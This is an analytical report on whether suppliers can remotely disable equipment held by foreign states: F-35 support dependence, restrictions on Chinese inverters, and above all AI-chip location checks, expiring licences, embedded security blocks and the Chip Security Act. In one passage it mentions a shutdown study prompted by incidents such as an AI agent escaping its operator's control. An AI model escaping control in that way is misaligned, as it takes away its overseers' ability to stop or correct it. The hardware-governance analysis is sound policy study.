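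Critics reply that the United States does not need a kill switch. Before a mission, ground crews load the F-35 with data files that help its sensors recognise enemy radars and missiles. The files go out of date as the enemy changes its equipment, and most buyers rely on American facilities to prepare them. The aircraft's software and its computerised maintenance system also come from the United States. User countries share a pool of spare parts, so an air force that loses access to it cannot simply rely on its own stock. Xataka On goes furthest, arguing that this dependence is functionally equivalent to a kill switch.

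Ending American support would weaken an F-35 fleet slowly. The jets would still fly, but old data files would make them easier to detect, and they would become harder to repair each month. Nobody has published an estimate of how long a fleet would remain useful without American help. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States cut off parts in 1979, but the F-14 depended far less on software.

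The Swiss statement and the critics can therefore both be right. Switzerland may need nobody's permission to fly its jets on the first day of a war and still be unable to keep them effective through a long one. How much this matters depends on whom a buyer expects to fight. An ally fighting Russia would probably have American support, but an ally in a war that Washington opposed might have only the parts and data it already had.

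### What buyers did

The governments that acted on inverters mostly restricted the connection or future purchases and left installed equipment in place. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) and the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describe most of the rules below.

| Buyer | Measure | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Limits remote control of inverters, since May 2025 for new plants and May 2026 for existing ones | Use of Chinese inverters, some of them after refitting |
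| India | Requires inverters in a rooftop subsidy scheme to send data only to servers in India | Use of Chinese inverters |
| European Union | Since April 2026, withholds EU money from projects with inverters from China and three other countries, with transition periods | Use of installed inverters; purchases without EU money |
| United States | Since July 2026, refuses approval for new models of foreign-made grid inverters unless they receive an exemption | Sale and use of models approved earlier |

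Lithuania has the most direct defence against remote shut-off. pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes it as a ban on Chinese remote access to the management systems of solar, wind and storage plants. Plants can keep their cheap Chinese inverters as long as the manufacturer cannot access them remotely. Households can do something similar with a small local computer, according to *Deye*, a page on the Consumer Action Taskforce's volunteer-run wiki. The available software supports many Deye inverters but not the small balcony models.

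But an owner who isolates equipment gives up remote repairs and has to find another way to install security updates, which the hacked French freezer controllers had lacked. American regulators faced the same choice. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes a government finding that remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". Yet the FCC let makers keep sending software updates to models it had already approved until at least January 2029. The updates make the inverters harder for criminals to attack, but they require the remote connections that worried the government. A presidential order in August gave the Department of Energy powers that could extend to installed equipment.

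It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear of a shutdown. The American rule came months after the Department of Energy had found nothing malicious, and it also applies to inverters from allied countries. The government also complained in its finding that the United States had no secure supply chain of its own, so the rule was probably meant partly to protect American factories. The European rule looks more like a security measure, because Japanese and South Korean companies can still supply EU-funded projects. *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats* (Pacheco, 2026) reports that a European official cited classified evidence from several member states, but outsiders cannot judge how good that evidence is.

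Two rival suppliers, EG4 Electronics and its partner Luxpowertek, took advantage of the Deye shutdown by promising not to disable their customers' inverters. The promise may reassure homeowners, but it does not remove the companies' ability to disable the equipment.

In March 2025 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of his country's plan to buy 88 F-35s, and Portugal's defence minister also voiced doubts about buying the jet. Gizmodo points out that neither mentioned a kill switch. Canada is contractually committed to only 16 of the jets, according to the National Security Journal, and the Swedish company Saab has been offering its Gripen instead. The Gripen would not give critics of dependence on Washington what they want, a weapon that no supplier can control, because its engine is American and the United States has to approve its export.

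### Customers who kept buying

Customers have a reason to cut the connection or buy elsewhere if a supplier disables equipment, or even if they only suspect that it could. Each customer who does so makes it harder for the supplier to disable that customer's equipment in the next crisis. Ruter's firewalls and Lithuania's law are examples, though the suppliers had not disabled anything in either case. Such suspicion is hard to dispel because a supplier cannot easily prove that a complicated machine has no means of being disabled remotely. China's suspicion of Nvidia's AI chips has put the American company in much the same position as Yutong. Ukraine has looked for alternatives to Starshield since the limits of October 2026.

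But many customers kept buying Chinese inverters. In 2025, the year after the Deye shutdown, China still had around 80 percent of the world's capacity to make them. The IEA estimates that choosing a supplier from outside the countries the EU considers high-risk adds just under 2 percent to the cost of a large solar project, but about 20 percent to the cost of a home system with some of the smaller types of inverter. Large power companies can therefore afford to switch from Chinese suppliers more easily than households can. European companies were exploring suppliers outside China by August 2026, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by PV Tech, expects the EU's funding rule to affect at most about 14 percent of solar demand up to 2030, so most new European installations could continue to use Chinese inverters.

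Partial isolation also protects a grid less than it protects a bus company. If control of 4 gigawatts is enough to cause serious disruption and 200 gigawatts are exposed, buyers would have to isolate 196 gigawatts, or 98 percent, to bring the exposed capacity down to that threshold. This is a worst case because it assumes one person could command all Chinese-made inverters. A single company would control fewer. Huawei, the largest maker, had 29 percent of world shipments in 2022. But even if half of Europe's plants disconnected, a large maker could still reach more than 4 gigawatts. Ruter, by contrast, fully protects each bus it isolates, whatever other operators do.

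Fighter jets are a harder test of the argument. Denmark had more reason to worry than most because President Trump was demanding Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. Its government still announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 F-35s on top of the 27 it had already ordered. Britain had announced in June that it would buy 12 more. Neither could get a comparable stealth fighter from a European company, and both had already paid to train pilots and mechanics on the F-35. They also could not keep the jets and cut the connection, as Ruter could with its buses, because the F-35 depends on a supply of data and parts. Buyers can stockpile parts, but the threat data they store goes out of date.

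## Whether AI chips could be disabled in a state's hands

People now propose remote disabling more often for AI chips than for any other equipment. These processors perform very large numbers of simple calculations at once, and companies link thousands of them in data centers to train and run AI models. A chip does the same arithmetic in its fifth year as in its first, whereas the threat data stored for an F-35 goes out of date. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers take some there anyway.

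Nobody has shown that any AI chip on the market has a remote off-switch, so the evidence consists of designs, not observed shutdowns. Whether a supplier could disable a chip in a state's hands depends on where the control is located, whether the supplier can reach the chip and distinguish it from others, and how capable the state's engineers are.

### What a chip needs from its maker

A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's network, but an AI chip runs locally, and its holder only has to supply electricity, cooling and data. A chip in Shenzhen would therefore keep working even if Nvidia shut down all its servers.

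The chip does depend on Nvidia for its firmware, which starts it up, and its drivers, the programs on the host computer that pass work to it. According to an Nvidia document that Petrie quotes, the H100, a widely used AI chip, checks that its firmware is genuine before starting. This makes it hard for a holder to install its own firmware, but the copy already on the chip does not wear out. Old drivers also keep running old software, although new AI programs may need newer drivers. Training a large model also takes fast cables and switches to carry results between chips. Nvidia makes some of the fastest links, but many companies, including Chinese ones, sell ordinary network switches.

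Chips also break. Suppose that 5 percent of a captured cluster fails each year and the holder can get no replacements. Of 10,000 chips,

10,000 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 7,700

would still work after five years. By then newer chips would probably have left them far behind, so the holder would lose more to obsolescence than to the lack of spares. Support withdrawal would hurt a chip cluster even more slowly than it hurt Russia's airliners, which is why the proposals rely on other means.

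### Checking where a chip is

One group of proposals would locate chips without stopping them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method that measures the delay in a chip's replies. Modern GPUs (graphics processing units, the commonest kind of AI chip) can prove their identity cryptographically with a secret key stored inside. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no more than

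300,000 × t / 2 kilometres

away. Suppose a chip's papers place it in Kuala Lumpur, but smugglers have taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. It needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen. The holder can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed one up.

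Engineers have demonstrated the location verification method on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, it can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of several nearby warehouses it is in.

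Location checks fail if the holder can extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from a machine near the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it unclear whether current chips could resist this. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, replies that a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the checks as highly effective but note that they reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, and recommend combining them with inspections.

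Inspections can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. A replica with no chip inside could not have replied to a landmark server.

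A chip's location does not identify its user. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press. SpaceX had the same difficulty until Ukraine supplied an allowlist, which let it refuse service to all other terminals. But an authority that locates a missing chip by timing its replies cannot stop it from working unless the chip also contains a lock.

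### Licences that a chip checks for itself

The modern proposals for such a lock date from 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described operating licences for chips in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied the same idea that year. Petrie, who built on both, calls it "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises a milder design that RAND also considered. This "fixed set" approach would limit a chip's networking so that its owner could combine it with others in a small group but not in a large cluster.

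Petrie's 2024 scheme, in which each licence covers one chip for a set number of clock cycles, could run in firmware. He estimated that a maker could deliver it within a year, even to chips already sold, but their owners would have to install the update. He suggested making installation a condition of keeping a warranty or buying more chips. Neither would sway a government that had smuggled or seized its chips, so a lock has to be in place before the government gets them.

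The scheme would also prevent owners from going back to older firmware that lacked the lock. But Petrie warned that if one official release had a flaw, holders could exploit it indefinitely on chips last updated before the flaw was fixed. Captured chips would never receive the fix, just as a stolen combine kept offline receives no updates.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the lock from firmware into the chip's circuits. This design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls an operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or directing data to the right place, and works independently:

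1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and refuses to perform its operation.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops again.

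The holder cannot reuse an old licence because it matches a different random number. The chip also loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. A device with an ordinary expiring permission has, on average, about half the term left when someone seizes it, but these chips would need new licences as soon as someone unplugged them.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Nobody has yet built such a chip, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of these designs, describes enforcement inside the hardware as largely theoretical. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) examines a milder option, slowing a chip down.

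### Why designers prefer a permission that expires

Petrie chose a lock that closes by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded from radio and in an unknown location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what reaches the device.

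The designers disagree much more about how long a permission should last. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a signal that each data-center chip would have to receive every minute. A stolen chip would stop almost at once, but every lawful data center would also stop if the signal failed for longer than a minute. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or carry licences in by hand.

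Longer licences give a state more time. It could also save up licences before defying the regulator. To discourage this, Petrie's 2024 design would require chips to prove they had used their old licences before the regulator issued more.

### Whether a state could unlock the chips

The case for chip licences rests largely on how many chips an attacker would have to unlock. To train a leading AI model, a state needs thousands of working chips, whereas the Polish engineers had only a few trains to unlock. With security blocks, the attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

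Whether he is right depends on how much of the attacker's work carries over from one chip to the next. If finding a method costs F, applying it to each chip costs c, and the state has n chips, the average cost per chip is

F/n + c.

The main threat Petrie considers is a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. If the project spent its whole budget on finding a way to unlock the chips, unlocking 10,000 of them would cost $100,000 each, several times the price of a new H100. With 100,000 chips, the cost would fall to $10,000 each. If the method used a flaw in firmware, each additional chip would cost almost nothing to unlock, because one altered file may unlock every identical chip. If engineers had to work on each chip's circuits, the cost per additional chip would be high and the work would be slow. Ten laboratories that each unlocked one chip a day would need 1,000 days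 for 10,000 chips.

Petrie treats a state as an "ambitious" threat, which is harder to defend against. A state has physical access to the chips and need not hide what it is doing. Its experts may know of unpublished weaknesses, and it may have helped design or manufacture the chips. He recommends putting several kinds of security block on each chip so that finding a weakness in one does not defeat them all.

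In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one model, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely. The limit is only loosely comparable to licences because it had to distinguish mining from other work, which Petrie considers harder than turning a chip on or off. Still, NiceHash was a private company working with ordinary cards, and it removed the limit in little more than a year.

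*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates firmware licences on current chips as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It suggests that security cameras and similar measures might make up for this. However, a state that had seized the chips would be unlikely to let anyone install cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is also pessimistic about newer hardware, because severe problems remain unsolved and security features have a mixed record at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a more modest case for firmware controls, arguing that they reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips.

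A lock could still be useful even if a state eventually breaks it. If chips are useful for five years and the state needs a hypothetical two years to break the lock, it loses the first 40 percent of their useful life, when they compare best with the newest chips. No published test shows how long any of these locks would hold.

A state that obtained the authority's signing key could issue valid licences for every chip it held, without having to break the chips' security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names forged licences as a major risk. In 2022 hackers stole certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software, and criminals then used them to pass off malicious programs as Nvidia's. Those certificates did not control any chips, but the theft shows that a company with strong reason to guard its signing secrets can still lose them.

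The embedded design would make the key harder to protect, because each block on each chip needs its own licences. In one of Petrie's calculations, there are a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. The authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, so it could not leave the key in a vault. Petrie proposes tamper-resistant signing machines, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must sign together. These precautions limit the damage from one theft, but if the parties are governments, each may be able to hold up everybody's licences. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would also stop all the chips permanently.

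### Who can shut down a data center

In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared ways of shutting down AI systems. They were studying AI incidents, such as an AI agent escaping its operator's control, not captured equipment. Several American politicians had by then proposed mandatory AI kill switches, and some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown. The CSET analysis divides the equipment and software behind an AI system into levels, each with "intervention owners", the people with technical control over it. An operator might block a single network address or disconnect a whole data center. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the trouble comes from, how to stop it with the least disruption, and who can do so.

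In an ordinary data center, the electricity company, the network provider, the building's operator and the chips' owner can each stop the chips from running. Once a government has seized the building, it controls all of these parties or can replace them. Only a licensing authority abroad could then still disable the chips, provided that they needed its licences to run.

Rented chips are different because a state-backed company that rents them in another country never possesses them. The cloud provider can close the company's account without any special hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes cutting off a cloud customer as highly feasible and already common. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would restrict such remote use by Chinese companies. But the provider has to know who its customer is, and a front company can rent chips as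 easily as front men registered Starlink terminals for Russia.

### The H20 and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker AI chip designed to meet American rules on exports to China. The American government had agreed only weeks earlier to let sales resume. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator pointed out that some American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" for remote access or control (Fortune, 2025).

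The regulator published no technical finding, and no one has publicly identified a shut-off in the H20 since. The accusation resembles the F-35 rumour, but it had more basis because American politicians had openly discussed such controls.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, posted in August 2025, Nvidia opposed adding kill switches to chips. It argued that a kill switch would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

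Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying this because it wanted to keep selling to China. Its worry about a single point of failure is still sound, and Petrie's concern about stolen keys is a version of it. Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors applies less well to a published design whose purpose every buyer knows, though buyers might refuse the chip because they know its purpose. The American industry group ITI made this argument about mandatory tracking in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, predicting that tracking would push important customers towards suppliers outside the United States.

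China's response to the H20 offers some support for the prediction. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip. But China also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, and the security concern may have been a convenient reason to give.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. A July draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, certifications by American companies, location checks with landmark servers and other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security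 Act* (Rehman, 2026) says the committee's text gave the department a year to require a way of detecting diverted chips. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, which would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

The bill does not require a kill switch, though its opponents have suggested that it does. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this a prohibition, but the quoted clause only means that the Act does not require such mechanisms. A chip maker could still add one, and Congress could require one in a later law.

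The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

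On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software can check the location and identity of chips and already monitors more than 100,000. Nvidia gave no starting date. When the company first described the software, it was optional and customers installed it themselves, and Nvidia said it could read data but not change how a GPU runs. TechSpot concluded that Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden country but could not deactivate it. A government that seized the chips could also remove the software.

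Senator Tim Scott backed including the Chip Security Act, among other measures, in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 4 December. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China.

If the Act passes, American officials will be better able to detect when a chip is in the wrong country, but they will not be able to turn it off. Location checks could later become part of a system for disabling chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an authority could make a chip's licence depend on its reported location, which would create the geofence that the bill avoids requiring.

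### Which cases resemble which designs

| Case | Closest equivalent for AI chips | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesters from Melitopol | A shut-off command sent over a network | The looters left the harvesters online; a state can run chips offline |
| ASML's machines in Taiwan | Ending firmware updates, drivers and parts | EUV machines need constant servicing; chips need very little |
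| Russian Starlink terminals | A cloud provider closing an account | SpaceX kept the satellites; whoever seizes a chip has the part that does the work |
| Starshield speed limit | A control that slows a chip down | SpaceX could apply its limit from its own network; a chip needs the control built in |
| Relocation locks on machine tools | A licence that depends on location | A machine tool works indefinitely if nobody moves it; a licensed chip stops when its licence runs out |
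| Polish trains | A lock in firmware | The trains' locks needed no renewal from outside, and the engineers had few trains to repair |
| Airliners kept in Russia | A captured cluster without its maker's support | Airliners wear out in use and need regular parts; chips mostly become obsolete |
| Deye inverters | An online check of whether a device is authorised | Inverters without a connection apparently kept working; a licensed chip would not |

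In the Starlink cut-off of February 2026, the most successful case, SpaceX controlled which terminals received service from its own computers. A licensing authority that renewed licenses only for approved chips would be running an allowlist much like Ukraine's, but each chip would have to enforce its own license, using circuits that the holder could examine for years. A supplier would have SpaceX's kind of control only over chips that users rent in someone else's data center.

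Relocation locks are the closest existing equivalent to a licence. They would be the best guide to how a licensed chip might fare in a hostile state, but too little is known about locked machines in Russia. The evidence from the Polish trains is clearer, and it suggests that a firmware lock could be defeated. It is weaker evidence about thousands of locks built into a chip's circuits, which an engineer cannot remove by changing a program.

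Another problem is that owners may not know their equipment is unauthorised, as may have been true of some inverter owners in the Deye shutdown. The same could happen with second-hand AI chips. A hospital or university might buy some in good faith and later learn from the licensing authority that an earlier owner had smuggled them.
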